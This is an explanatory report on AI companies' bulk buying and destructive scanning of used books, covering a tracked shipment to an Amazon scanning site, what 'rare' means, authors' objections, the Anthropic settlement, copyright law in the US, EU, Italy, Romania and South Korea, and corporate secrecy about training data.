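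Maiberg (2026), in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, described the book's route. It flew from an airport in California to Milwaukee, Wisconsin. Later that day it reached a warehouse about 30 miles south, near Kenosha, belonging to the shipping company Trifinity, where it stayed for about two weeks. It then went west, apparently by truck. The AirTag showed it near Colorado Springs and, overnight, at a truck stop in Grand Junction, Colorado. The next day it arrived at LAS8, an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas.

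LAS8 mostly prints books to order, but the signal came from the north end of the building. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reported that Amazon employees on a workers' forum described that end as a separate operation with its own code, VGT3. The employees said that some of them received books and scanned the barcodes while others cut off the bindings. The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book* reported that VGT3 had run out of books to scan earlier in the year and that some employees worried it would close.

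A week later 404 Media interviewed someone who had unpacked boxes there. The worker had seen brand-new books, some still sealed, alongside old library stock, books from the University of London, papers presented to the British Parliament, many German and Russian books and whole pallets of Japanese ones. Colleagues scanned the barcodes to remove duplicates. Others cut off the spines, fed the pages through at least 20 scanners and threw the loose sheets into cardboard containers, where pages from different books mixed. According to 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, the worker thought some of the books "might be rare", but was judging by how obscure they looked.

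Amazon has not confirmed any of this, saying only that it buys books commercially to improve its "products and services". GeekWire, which received the same statement, considered whether the scans might have another purpose. Amazon has let customers search inside books for two decades, but that service uses files from publishers and doesn't require cutting up used copies. The worker recalled an early explanation that the scans were for Kindles, but did not believe it. AI training is the most likely purpose, though the evidence is circumstantial.

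The test is strong evidence of where the order went and, together with the workers' accounts, of what happens at the site. It is weaker evidence about rarity, because Maiberg called the tracked book rare without giving its title or the number of surviving copies. No one saw that book being cut, although nothing suggests it was spared.

### Why this evidence does not implicate Anthropic

404 Media's investigation implicates Amazon, not Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but nothing published suggests that the two companies share scans or that VGT3 works for anyone but Amazon.

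The other orders have not been traced to Anthropic either. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said the company had never bought from Zoom Books and repeated its denial about rare and antiquarian books. Anthropic could still have bought Zoom Books' stock through another dealer, but the burden of proof is on the accuser, and nobody has produced an invoice, a shipping record or a tracking signal. Anthropic is the company best known for cutting up books, but that is not enough to attribute a bulk order to it.

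Some newspapers still linked Anthropic to the German orders. The summary of *KI-Training*, an article in the eastern German regional newspaper MOZ, states that Anthropic has huge numbers of books bought and destroyed in scanning. Its headline is about an AI company buying books from Germany, so a reader would naturally conclude that Anthropic was behind the German orders.

Wagner's books went to Chicago, and the book with the AirTag spent two weeks in a warehouse an hour or so north of the city. The two cases may still be unrelated, because Chicago is one of the largest freight centres in the United States and many shipments pass through the area. According to Westminster Extra's *‘AI behemoths’ buy books no one wants*, a London bookseller was sure that several companies ordering from him were one organisation, because the orders followed the same pattern and went to similar addresses. He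 may be right, but he could not name the organisation. He also said that it was "not like someone's buying the last copy and destroying it".

### Why ordering by ISBN misses the oldest books

An ISBN is a number that identifies one edition of a book. The system dates only from around 1970, so a company that orders from a list of ISBNs will miss most earlier books, including illuminated manuscripts and Victorian first editions. *AI Book Scanning* (List, 2026), a column on the technology site Hackaday, made this its main objection to headlines about rare books.

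Booksellers' observations support this. One told Maiberg, in a passage quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData, that very large orders never included the very rare books that lack ISBNs. The bookseller suspected that AI companies were working through the whole list of ISBNs to scan every printed book. The barcode scanning at VGT3 is consistent with that, although a warehouse might also scan barcodes just to track its stock.

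The protection is incomplete. An online listing may carry the ISBN of a modern reprint when the seller actually has an older copy. A company that orders by ISBN could then receive a much older book than it asked for, and unless someone at the scanning site noticed, the book would be cut up like any other. The ISBN system also leaves out many recent books, because publishers in some countries adopted ISBNs only in the 1980s and many small presses never did.

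List went further and argued that any book published since 1970 that is both rare and valuable is probably safe, because somebody will have looked after it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover books that are rare and cheap. Those are the ones at risk, because a bulk buyer with no interest in price will take an $8 local history as readily as an $8 thriller. A low price isn't evidence that many copies exist, since even a rare book is cheap when few people want it.

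### What "rare" means

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several different things.

| Description | What it means | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Few copies survive, or few libraries hold one | Library catalogues and specialist bibliographies | An edition with one known surviving copy |
| Out of print | The publisher no longer sells new copies | The publisher's catalogue | An old bestseller that charity shops still have in quantity |
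| Hard to buy | Few copies are on sale at the moment | Online marketplaces | A monograph that 300 libraries hold but only one dealer is selling |
| Expensive | Buyers will pay a lot for a copy | Dealers' and auction prices | A signed first edition of a famous novel |

A book can be out of print without being rare or the last copy. The Bismarck biography that Wagner sold is from 1980 and may well be out of print, but HEIST put "Rare Berlin Books" in its headline. The Serbian weekly Vreme wrote that thousands of rare books were disappearing from European shops, then described them as mostly professional literature from the 1970s. Such books may be hard to buy, and a few may be rare, but age and obscurity don't prove that a book is rare.

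Derek Walker of McNaughtan's, an Edinburgh bookshop, judges the loss by how many copies remain. If a publisher printed 100 copies of an academic text and libraries already hold 75, he does not think destroying another copy is a great loss. But he has also sold the only known surviving copy of an eighteenth-century edition, and told the BBC that it would be "a much more significant problem" if someone bought a book like that to destroy it, according to The Next Web. Ordering by ISBN does not threaten books that old, because they have no ISBNs.

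Stuart Manley of Barter Books in Northumberland received one bulk order as large as a normal week's sales. According to The Next Web, he thought the world could do without "five million copies of The Da Vinci Code". Irish dealers had orders for books on much less familiar subjects. *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* (Hyland, 2026) mentions marriage litigation in medieval England and agricultural implements in eighteenth-century Africa. Few people would miss a bookshop's copy of books like these, but it is worth checking how many copies libraries hold.

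### Checking three titles from the 2077AI list

NL Times named three of the books that 2077AI wanted: *Distinct Element Modelling in Geomechanics* by K.R. Saxena (1999), *Laser Shock Peening of Advanced Ceramics* by Pratik Shukla (2018), and *Barrett's Traditional Fairy Tales* (2021), a study of Irish folklore. The titles sound obscure, and the newspaper's headline referred to "obscure editions". Neither NL Times nor Fortune reported how many libraries hold them, so their rarity is unknown.

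A checker would start with WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of thousands of libraries around the world. Searching by ISBN alone would miss other editions, because the hardback, paperback and e-book each have their own number, so the checker would also search by author and title. They would then separate printed copies from electronic ones, since a library that subscribes to an e-book may lose it when the subscription ends. They would also look for a copy in a national library, which has a duty to keep it.

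The two recent books are unlikely to need saving, because their publishers may still be selling them and almost certainly produced them from digital files. Saxena's book should be checked first because it is older, and an engineering title from 1999 may never have had an electronic edition. Even so, many countries at the time required publishers to deposit new books in a national library, so a copy may survive there.

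Walker's figures show how the count would affect the answer. Suppose one of these books had 100 copies, with 75 in libraries and five of the other 25 on sale. If one AI company buys a copy and cuts it up, 99 remain. If five companies do the same, none are left on sale, but 95 remain, including all 75 in libraries. If those five had been the only copies left, the companies would have destroyed the last of the edition. Each would have destroyed just one book and, without comparing lists, could not have known what the others were doing.

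### A title list would settle most of it

Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing a list of the books it scanned, with the ISBN or publication details of each edition and the number of copies it destroyed. Librarians could match the list against their catalogues by computer, set aside the titles held by hundreds of libraries, and concentrate on those held by few or none.

The companies already have most of this information. Anthropic built its own catalogue of the scans, and VGT3 needs a record of its books to remove duplicates by barcode. But the barcode check compares a book only with Amazon's own collection. It would stop the company from cutting up a second copy of a bestseller, but would let through a book that no library owned, because Amazon would not have scanned it yet. Before cutting, a company could check the same barcode against library catalogues and set aside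 any book with fewer than, say, five recorded copies.

A company worried that a full list would help its competitors or invite lawsuits could give the list in confidence to a national library, which could check it and publish only the results. A sample would be less useful. If librarians checked 1,000 titles at random and found no rare ones, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the collection was rare. In a collection of two million titles, that could still mean up to 6,000 rare books.

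Even a complete list of the destroyed books would leave some doubt about whether any were last copies. Catalogues omit many small libraries and all private collections, so a title missing from them may still survive, and a library may have lost a book that its catalogue still lists. The list also wouldn't record the notes, bindings and owners' marks in the destroyed copies. But it would give people specific titles to look for instead of a general fear.

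A trial could begin with the list 2077AI sent out, since de Vries has already shared it with journalists. At one minute per title, one person could look up all 3,001 books in about 50 hours.

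## Authors' consent, and the law in Europe and South Korea

Most authors mainly object that a company copied their work to build a commercial product without asking them, and that they earned nothing when it bought their books second-hand. A list of titles would not satisfy them, because this complaint has little to do with whether the books were rare.

### What authors object to

The Authors Guild (2025), which represents American writers, complained to the White House science office that AI companies use creative work without permission or payment and without giving its creators "any control whatsoever". It asked why authors, alone among the industry's suppliers, should "subsidize AI companies".

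The European Writers' Council, a federation of writers' organisations from 34 countries including Italy, makes the same complaint. Two Italian members of the European Parliament invited it to a meeting in April 2026. In its statement, *Stakeholder Roundtable on "Copyright and AI"* (2026), the council said that developers had built AI applications from millions of books "without our consent". That complaint was about training in general, but on 25 September the council also denounced the "shredding" of books and called on European politicians to take a firm stand.

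In November the Irish Writers Union told a parliamentary committee that technology firms had bought around two million used books to scan and destroy, according to Entangled Text's *Irish Writers Union tells lawmakers AI firms bought 2 million used books* (2026). The number probably comes from the top of the range in the proposal to Anthropic. The same week, Australian authors and publishers were among 36 groups that launched a petition, "Not AI's to Take", to demand permission and payment before any AI training.

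Authors lose very little in royalties when a buyer chooses a used copy over a new one. The European Writers' Council's *EWC Position Paper on the 5th Anniversary of the entry into force* (2026) puts a writer's usual share at 5% to 8% of the price of a pocket edition. If Anthropic had bought a €10 paperback new, its author would have earned 50 to 80 cents.

Licensing a book for AI training can cost far more than buying and scanning it. The European Writers' Council's *EWC stays cautious on the Anthropic settlement proposal for U.S. copyright claims* (2025) cites a deal between Microsoft and the publisher HarperCollins at $5,000 per non-fiction title for three years. At that price, a million titles would cost $5 billion, whereas Anthropic reportedly spent tens of millions of dollars on its whole scanning programme. Most old paperbacks would fetch far less, but the gap is wide enough to support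 the answer in the Irish Times headline on Carolan's *Why are AI firms bulk buying and pulping books?* (2026): "Because it's cheaper than paying writers".

Payment would not satisfy every author. The council says a spring 2025 survey of its members showed that over half of Europe's 1.2 million active book authors did not want their books used for training. The council represents about 250,000 writers, so it seems to have applied their answers to a much larger group. Still, some authors clearly want the right to refuse, whatever the payment, and a compulsory payment scheme would take that right away.

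The objection that authors did not consent is weaker against buying the books than against scanning them. Second-hand sales have never paid authors, and nobody expects a reader to ask permission before buying a used novel. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction* (2026), from an American group that lobbies for copyright owners, accepts that companies may destroy books they have bought, but not that they may digitise them. Authors also sell print, audio and electronic rights separately, as the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* stresses. The Guild sees no reason why Anthropic should get a free e-book with a hardback when other buyers don't.

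### Which foreign authors the settlement paid

Anthropic's settlement paid for pirated files and not for scans, but it is the only money that authors abroad have received or can expect from the case. Eligibility doesn't depend on where they live. The class in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* consists of people who own the right to reproduce a listed book that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi. The book must have an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, and it must have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

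Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a legal post for readers outside the United States, explains that a British author or a German publisher could qualify with a registered work. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) told readers that the definition excluded foreign works, which fairly describes the effect but not the rule. Few foreign publishers register, because American copyright protects their books anyway. Registration mainly gives the owner access to statutory damages, sums of $750 to $150,000 per work that a court can award without proof of loss, and a publisher in Bucharest, for example, had little reason to prepare for an American lawsuit.

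Eligibility therefore depends on the edition. Suppose an Italian novelist's book came out in Milan in 2012, and an American publisher published an English translation in 2014 and registered it promptly. If Anthropic downloaded the American edition, the novelist can probably claim. The Italian edition would almost certainly not qualify, even if Anthropic downloaded that too. A Romanian novelist whose work has never appeared in the United States would get nothing. The Korean originals of Han Kang's and Hwang Sok-yong's books would not qualify either, whether or not their English translations do.

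Nobody has published a count of claimants by country. The European Writers' Council expected the list to include "only a few translated European writers".

Authors who qualify may still have to argue over their share. The settlement normally splits the payment equally between author and publisher. Guidance from the Irish Writers Union suggests that many Irish authors can claim all of it, because their American publisher holds only a sub-licence from a European one. An Italian author with a similar contract could try the same argument. Translators can claim a share if they earn royalties but not if they took a flat fee, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025).

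Everyone else keeps the right to sue. But without registration, they would have to prove how much money the copying cost them, and lawyers' fees would probably exceed anything they could recover for one book.

### A used novel in Las Vegas

A hypothetical case makes the laws on scanning easier to compare. A company buys a used copy of a 2012 novel for the equivalent of €4, cuts off the spine, scans the pages and pulps them. It intends to keep the file permanently and later trains a model on it. The author is alive and was never asked for consent, and the book's copyright page has no notice about AI.

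Whether this happens in Las Vegas, Milan, Bucharest or Seoul, the company may generally pulp the paper. The scan is another matter.

In Las Vegas, the company would rely on Alsup's ruling that replacing a purchased book with a scan is fair use, and so is training on it. Other American judges do not have to agree. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reported that Meta won a similar case because the authors had too little evidence. Authors with more evidence might do better.

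The Authors Guild and the Copyright Alliance both think Alsup ignored earlier rulings on changes of format. Their best example is *Capitol Records v. ReDigi*. ReDigi let people resell music downloads and deleted the seller's file as the buyer's copy arrived, so the number of copies stayed the same. But in 2018 an appeals court in New York held that the transfer made a new copy and was not fair use. The same court later rejected the Internet Archive's fair use defence.

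These cases show that getting rid of the original does not automatically excuse a copy. But both defendants supplied copies to the public, while Anthropic kept its scans to itself. The New York court's decisions also do not bind judges in California or Nevada. The Copyright Alliance lists three more cases from the appeals circuit that covers those states, but one, about the music service MP3.com, came from a trial court in New York. A future appeal could go either way.

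### What Maurizio Borghi makes of the ruling

Maurizio Borghi, a law professor at the University of Turin and co-director of the Nexa Center for Internet and Society, gave his view in July, in the mailing-list discussion where he also expressed regret over the pulping. The computer scientist Enrico Nardelli had started the discussion by sharing a news story about the settlement.

Borghi thought Anthropic had essentially lost, and had paid because damages could have destroyed it. He called the company's statement that training on books is fair use a "half-truth" because it left out the ruling on the pirated files. He thought this ruling greatly narrows fair use in practice, since developers must now acquire their books lawfully. That requirement surprised him more than the approval of training, which he had more or less expected.

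Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in Paris, disagreed. He argued that if higher courts confirm the ruling, it will be an enormous win for AI companies, because they will be able to train on anything they can legally download. Borghi replied that a developer might still break a website's terms of use or bypass a paywall, and that one judgment had not yet settled American law.

In September 2025, the Italian newspaper L'Indipendente had already taken a position closer to Zacchiroli's. Its article *Anthropic paga 1,5 miliardi agli scrittori, ma il suo modello resta intoccabile* called Anthropic the real winner, since companies now only had to buy the books. The two views are compatible, because Anthropic lost on the files it already had and won on the method it had switched to. Borghi cited the Google Books decisions for his view that American courts allow the scanning of used books.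 Those decisions support him only in part, because Alsup approved Anthropic's scans mainly as a format change.

Borghi's emphasis on lawful acquisition also brings the American position closer to the European one, where lawful access is a written condition.

### The European exception for text and data mining

European law has no general fair use rule, so a company that copies a protected book needs either permission or an exception from a fixed list. In *AI Is Eating the Book World* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Jannis Lennartz considers this more predictable than the American approach but less able to produce a fair result in an unusual case. Many countries have an exception for private copying, but it covers individuals, not businesses.

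The European Union (2019) adopted Directive 2019/790, which added two exceptions for text and data mining. It defines such mining as automated analysis of text and data "in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Each member state had to write the exceptions into its own law.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as universities and libraries, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Authors cannot opt out. The institutions may keep the copies securely for research, including to verify their results. A commercial AI developer cannot use this article. It could try to work through a university, and the European Writers' Council complains that some institutions already share their collections with companies.

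Anyone, including companies, can rely on Article 4, but on stricter terms. The work must be "lawfully accessible", and its rights holder must not have expressly reserved the right to mine it. Whoever mines the work may keep the copies only for as long as mining requires.

#### Is a used book lawfully accessible?

No court has settled whether buying a book gives a company "lawful access" to it under the EU copyright directive. The simplest argument that it does is that the company owns the book. The directive's introductory text, in discussing research, mentions open access, subscriptions and "other lawful means", which seems to include buying a copy. Lennartz accepts that the words allow this wide reading, but doubts that it is compatible with authors' fundamental rights, given how much it would take from them. The argument against is that a buyer pays for a book to read, not for the right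 to make a digital copy.

The definition is also limited to analysis of text in digital form, and a paperback isn't digital. An author could argue that the exception begins only once a digital text exists, so it doesn't cover making one. The company would reply that article 4 allows copying "for the purposes of" mining, and that scanning is a necessary preparation. The German version of the exception supports the company because it refers to "digital or digitised" works, but other countries' versions leave more room for argument.

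#### How can the author of an old book opt out?

New books often carry a notice that reserves the right, but a novel published in 2012 could not have included one because the exception did not exist yet. For works that are not online, the directive lets owners reserve their rights by other means, such as a contract or a public declaration, so a publisher can still opt out for its old titles. But Lennartz points out that some publishers have closed, some authors have died, and few authors have a legal department.

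The Italian lawyer Tubère is more optimistic in *Sentenza storica in California*. She advises authors to state their conditions in the terms of use on their websites, and says that EU law gives full weight to their wishes. That may work for text on the website, but it is less clear that a company holding a used paperback would have to look for the author's site first.

There is also no central place to look for opt-outs. The European Writers' Council (2026) told the European Commission in May that the book sector had no working, comprehensive opt-out system. Nina George, a novelist who speaks for the council on AI, wrote in its June paper that "there will always be a file without rights reservation". The same is true of printed books. A company that buys the 2012 edition of a book won't see an opt-out printed in the 2025 edition, although a well-publicised declaration might cover both.

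#### How long may the company keep the scan?

Anthropic's plan for a permanent library fits this limit worse than it fits any other part of article 4. A European court could find that keeping a file for unspecified future purposes goes beyond what mining requires. The company might answer that it trains new models all the time and needs the same books for each, but if courts accepted that, the limit would restrict very little.

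Anthropic's best argument in Europe would therefore be that it made every copy for training, a claim Alsup rejected. In Italy or Romania, no exception would cover a scan unrelated to text and data mining.

### Milan and Bucharest

Italy put the article 4 exception into its copyright law in 2021 as article 70-quater. The Italian text allows copying from works "contained in networks or databases" to which the user has lawful access. A printed book is in neither, so an author in Italy could argue that the Italian exception does not cover it, even if the directive's does. The company would have to address this argument, though it might fail because Italian judges have to interpret national law in line with the directive where they can.

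Italy kept this wording in 2025, when it passed a general law on AI that added article 70-septies. The article confirms that AI systems, including generative ones, may mine text and data on the terms of the existing exceptions, and it again refers to material online or in databases. The same law made it an offence to extract text or data from such material in breach of those terms. An Italian author could therefore still argue that the exception does not cover a used paperback, but would find it hard to argue that it does not cover AI.

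Romania adopted the directive through Law 69 of 2022, which amended its 1996 copyright act. The Romanian version follows the European text more closely than Italy's does, so the company in Bucharest would face the general questions about used books, opt-outs and permanent storage, but not the Italian one. No Italian or Romanian court appears to have ruled on scanning printed books for AI.

EU law generally entitles authors to payment when public libraries lend their books, but the European Writers' Council says Romania has neglected for 25 years to introduce such payments. A Romanian novelist may earn nothing when a library lends their book, a dealer resells it or a company scans it, though only scanning makes a new copy.

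### *Art & Allposters* and the destroyed original

Alsup's format-change reasoning would probably fail in Europe, because the EU's highest court has rejected a similar argument. In *Art & Allposters* (C-419/13), Allposters sold licensed posters of well-known paintings and also offered them on canvas. To make a canvas version, it coated a poster with plastic, used a chemical process to lift the ink from the paper, and fixed the image to the canvas. This left the paper blank, so there was still only one copy of the picture.

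Pictoright, a Dutch organisation that manages artists' rights, objected to the sale of the canvases. Allposters answered that the copyright owners' control over each poster had ended when it was first sold. In January 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided for Pictoright, holding that permission to sell a paper poster did not extend to a canvas. The Court reasoned that moving the image to a new medium had created a new object, and that this counted as a new reproduction even though Allposters had reused the poster's ink.

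Allposters had a better argument than Anthropic in one respect, because it moved the original ink, while Anthropic made an entirely new image. Both could say they ended up with as many copies as they had bought. Alsup treated this as a reason to excuse the scan, but the European court asked whether the object was still the one that the copyright owner had allowed onto the market.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic did not sell its scans. Allposters sold its canvases, at much higher prices than the posters, and the Court's formal answer concerned putting them back on the market. Even so, the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over copying "by any means and in any form", even when the copy stays within the company that made it. A company in Milan therefore needs permission or an exception to scan a book, even if it destroys the paper copy afterwards.

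*Art & Allposters* rules out the argument that a scan merely replaces the paper copy, but it does not make destructive scanning illegal in Europe. Companies can still invoke article 4, which does not depend on what happens to the original. They could keep the book, donate it or rebind it without weakening their case, so they lack the legal incentive to destroy paper that Alsup's ruling gives American companies.

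### Does the exception cover AI training at all?

Many authors' organisations say the EU's exception for text and data mining does not cover AI training. The European Writers' Council argues that Parliament never meant the exception for generative AI, and calls it a "license to steal". It also wants the Commission to remove the exception, which suggests it is not certain of winning in court. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar, accepts that article 4 could regulate training but thinks that would be unwise. In Wolters Kluwer's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU*, he wrote that it would be irresponsible to choose a rule for such an important technology just because it "happens to be readily available".

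The strongest evidence that the exception applies to training is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under article 4. This requirement would have little point if the exception did not cover training.

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice may not settle the question of training. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the judges refuse to answer the two questions about training. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also thought training was not an "online use", and press publishers' special right covers only online uses.

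Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discussed the subject anyway, in case the judges disagreed. In his view, training involves copying protected works. He then considered whether the mining exception passes the three-step test, which requires every copyright exception to apply to a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm its owner. He found no such conflict or unreasonable harm. This suggests that the exception covers training, and it counts against the European Writers' Council, which complains that the Commission has avoided applying the test.

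His opinion is influential but does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December. The case is about articles on websites, so their ruling will not decide whether a company may scan a used paperback.

German courts have gone further, though also with digital material. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. It held that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover them. A month later an appeals court in Hamburg accepted that the exception could cover copying a photograph to prepare a dataset for AI training. The decisions concern different stages, so a company might lawfully scan a novel for training and still infringe copyright if its model memorised long passages.

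Politicians are pressing for change, but nothing they have done so far is binding. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission for fair payment and stricter transparency, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026). Technology companies warned that the burden could cripple European developers. In April the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a separate body whose members include Italy and Romania, considered a draft urging governments to clarify that mining exceptions "are not applicable to the training of AI systems". An EU country could not easily do this alone, because Article 4 obliges it to provide the exception and the Court of Justice decides how far that exception extends.

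### Seoul

South Korean law is closer to American law because it has a general fair use clause. Korea added the clause, now article 35-5 of its Copyright Act, after a trade agreement with the United States, and the clause took effect in 2012. It allows people to use a work without permission if the use does not conflict with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Judges consider four factors that closely resemble the American ones.

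The clause combines American factors with two parts of the three-step test that Szpunar applied. In 2016 legislators broadened the clause by removing a list of example purposes and an explicit reference to whether the use was commercial, so a commercial developer is not automatically at a disadvantage.

The company with the used novel would argue that training uses the text for a new purpose, that it bought the book, and that it replaced paper with a file nobody else can read. A Korean judge could consider all of this, including the pulping, because the fair-use factors are open-ended. The author would reply that the company copied the whole novel and avoided paying for a licence. Alsup's ruling might be persuasive but would not bind the court.

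A 2024 decision by South Korea's Supreme Court gives authors some encouragement. A public body that sets school examinations had posted past papers online, including passages from literary works, without a licence. An association that collects fees for writers sued, and the Court held that the posting was not fair use. The case is only loosely comparable to Anthropic's, because anyone could download the papers, whereas Anthropic keeps its scans private. But the decision shows that even a public educational purpose does not guarantee that a fair use defence will succeed.

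South Korean legislators have tried to write a more specific rule. A 2021 bill would have allowed automated analysis of works that the user could lawfully access, much like the European exception, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. In January 2025 the three main broadcasters sued Naver, the country's largest internet company, for training its AI on their news. In December 2025 a presidential committee on AI proposed legal changes to make copyrighted works easier to use for training, including letting developers use works first and pay later. Organisations of creators and copyright owners objected the following month.

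"Use first, pay later" would address only half of the authors' complaint, because Korean authors might be paid but companies would still not need their permission. Publishers called for compensation and stronger protection in October 2026, after the suspicious orders for used books, but the argument had already been going on for almost a year. As of early December, no Korean court appears to have decided whether AI training is fair use, and no special exception for it appears to have become law.

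### Where the scanning takes place

A company choosing a site for its scanner would compare the four cities roughly as follows.

| City | Rule the company would rely on | Does pulping the book help? | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Fair use | Yes, under Alsup's ruling | Whether other courts will follow him |
| Milan | Mining exception | No | Whether the Italian text covers printed books, and how long the scan may be kept |
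| Bucharest | Mining exception | No | Whether a used book is "lawfully accessible", and how long the scan may be kept |
| Seoul | Fair use | Possibly | No known ruling on AI training |

Las Vegas looks like the legally safest place to scan, and the company doesn't have to scan a book in the country where it bought it. Hyland reports that sellers increasingly send bulk orders to addresses in Europe, and that the books then go to the United States in containers. He finds this unsurprising because fair use is available in the United States. If a Bucharest dealer sells the novel and a contractor cuts it up and scans it in Nevada, the copying takes place under American law.

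This is because copyright is territorial, and each country's law generally governs copying within its borders. In the British case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain, so the judge never decided whether training there would have been lawful. Giancarlo Frosio, in the same discussion as Borghi, nevertheless counted the case among the rulings that favour AI training.

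The AI Act is meant to close this gap. Its introductory text says that anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU should respect European opt-outs, wherever the training took place. On that view, a declaration by a publisher in Bucharest could matter to a company scanning books in Las Vegas if the company also offers its model in Romania. But introductory text explains a law and does not create duties by itself, and regulators, not authors, enforce the Act. Szpunar's opinion also examines whether EU copyright can protect works against training abroad, but the Court may decide the case without answering that question. For now, the Romanian novelist would have to sue in the United States or hope that a regulator acts.

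## Secrecy and public trust in AI developers

"We don't want it to be known that we are working on this," someone at Anthropic wrote in a 2024 planning document for Project Panama. In a passage that Price reposted for librarians, the Washington Post quoted that sentence directly after one describing the project as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world". Le360 attributed the two sentences to different documents, but the Post's wording suggests they came from the same one. If so, "this" refers to the whole project, including the destruction of the books.

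When Anthropic started the project in early 2024, no court had ruled on scanning purchased books for AI. Neither the European Union nor California yet required developers to publish anything about their training data, so Anthropic had no general duty to announce the project. But the sentence shows that Anthropic wanted to keep the project secret, which goes further than not announcing it.

### Whether Anthropic expected disgust

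Landymore wrote in his Futurism headline that Anthropic "knew the public would be disgusted". "Disgusted" is his own word, and his article said more cautiously that the company "sounded self-conscious". The best evidence for his reading is Literary Hub's report, citing the Post, that the project "raised red flags for some inside Anthropic". But that evidence is second-hand, and the concerns may have been about copyright rather than public opinion.

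Landymore also quoted a Meta employee who did give a reason for wanting to avoid publicity, warning that press coverage of the company's use of pirated books "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". A company can therefore worry about bad press for reasons other than public disgust.

Anthropic may have wanted to hide the project from competitors, who could have started buying books too if they had learned of it. The company later fought to keep its quantities and suppliers' prices sealed, which fits this motive. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers on both sides asked for too much secrecy. Early in the case, after the judge had rejected every sealing request then before him, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California complained of "an epidemic of oversealing."

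Anthropic may also have kept its plans secret to keep book prices down. A dealer who knows that a rich AI company wants every book has a reason to charge more, and an extra $2 a copy would have added $2 million to the cost of each million books. Some suppliers might have refused to sell at all, as Ingram later offered to do on publishers' behalf. Turvey's team used the phrase "research library" with sellers, which would not have led them to expect that the books would be cut apart.

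Anthropic also had a legal reason for secrecy, even if it expected to win in court, because authors can't sue over copying they haven't heard of. Authors had sued OpenAI over training in 2023, and scanning purchased books, though legally safer than using pirated ones, was still untested in court.

Anthropic may have had several of these motives at once, and fear of bad publicity was probably one of them. Cutting up novels by machine would predictably look bad, and ISBNdb warned its own customers about this two years later. Landymore's reading is therefore plausible, but he presented an inference as something the documents "reveal". The sentence in the planning document proves that Anthropic wanted secrecy, but not that anyone there thought the project was wrong or that the company misled a court or a regulator. The rest of the document, or testimony from whoever wrote it, might explain the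 motive.

### Why critics expected more of Anthropic

Critics judged Anthropic's secrecy against its public image. The company calls itself "an AI safety and research company" and runs a website, the Transparency Hub, about its practices for "responsible AI development".

Tyler Johnston made the most careful version of this criticism in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, although his main subject was a legal filing, not the planning document. He argued that AI companies need "democratic legitimacy", which they earn by honestly trying to follow the few rules legislators impose on them. Anthropic has asked for more regulation of dangerous AI, and Johnston thought that if it treats a modest disclosure law as a formality, people have less reason to expect good faith under stricter laws. He also pointed out that the company can explain itself when it wants to, since it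 publishes informative accounts of its models' behavior, capabilities and even possible welfare. Johnston was not simply repeating the authors' case, as he called himself "something of a fair-use apologist".

Anthropic has been much more open about collecting web pages than about acquiring books. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that its crawler, the program that gathers pages, "operates transparently" and that website owners can easily identify its visits and signal their preferences. Authors had no comparable way to learn that Anthropic had bought and scanned their books.

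The usual reply is that AI developers seldom disclose where their data comes from, which National Law Review described as general practice in the industry. The law firm Goodwin explained that developers spend heavily on choosing and cleaning data, and that a competitor who knew the "secret recipe" could copy it. Johnston accepted part of this argument and thought Anthropic's California filing might be the best among its peers.

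The reply is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic is unusually secretive, but a weaker defense for a company that asks the public to trust it more than it trusts its rivals. The trade-secret argument is also stronger for a list of the books that engineers selected for training, since that could show a competitor what works well. A list of everything Anthropic bought would reveal less, because the stated aim was to scan every book in the world.

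### What developers must now publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as Claude, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and regulators could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect.

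The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains how companies should comply. They must name large public datasets, describe the websites they copied most from, and choose one of three very broad ranges for the amount of data. They need only describe private datasets in general terms, unless those datasets are publicly known. For sources that fit no other heading, they are asked for a "narrative description".

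No company has to list individual books, because the Commission reasoned that a list of works would go beyond a "summary" and wanted to protect trade secrets. The AI Office, which supervises compliance, will not check whether a particular work went into a model. It can fine a company for a deficient summary, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

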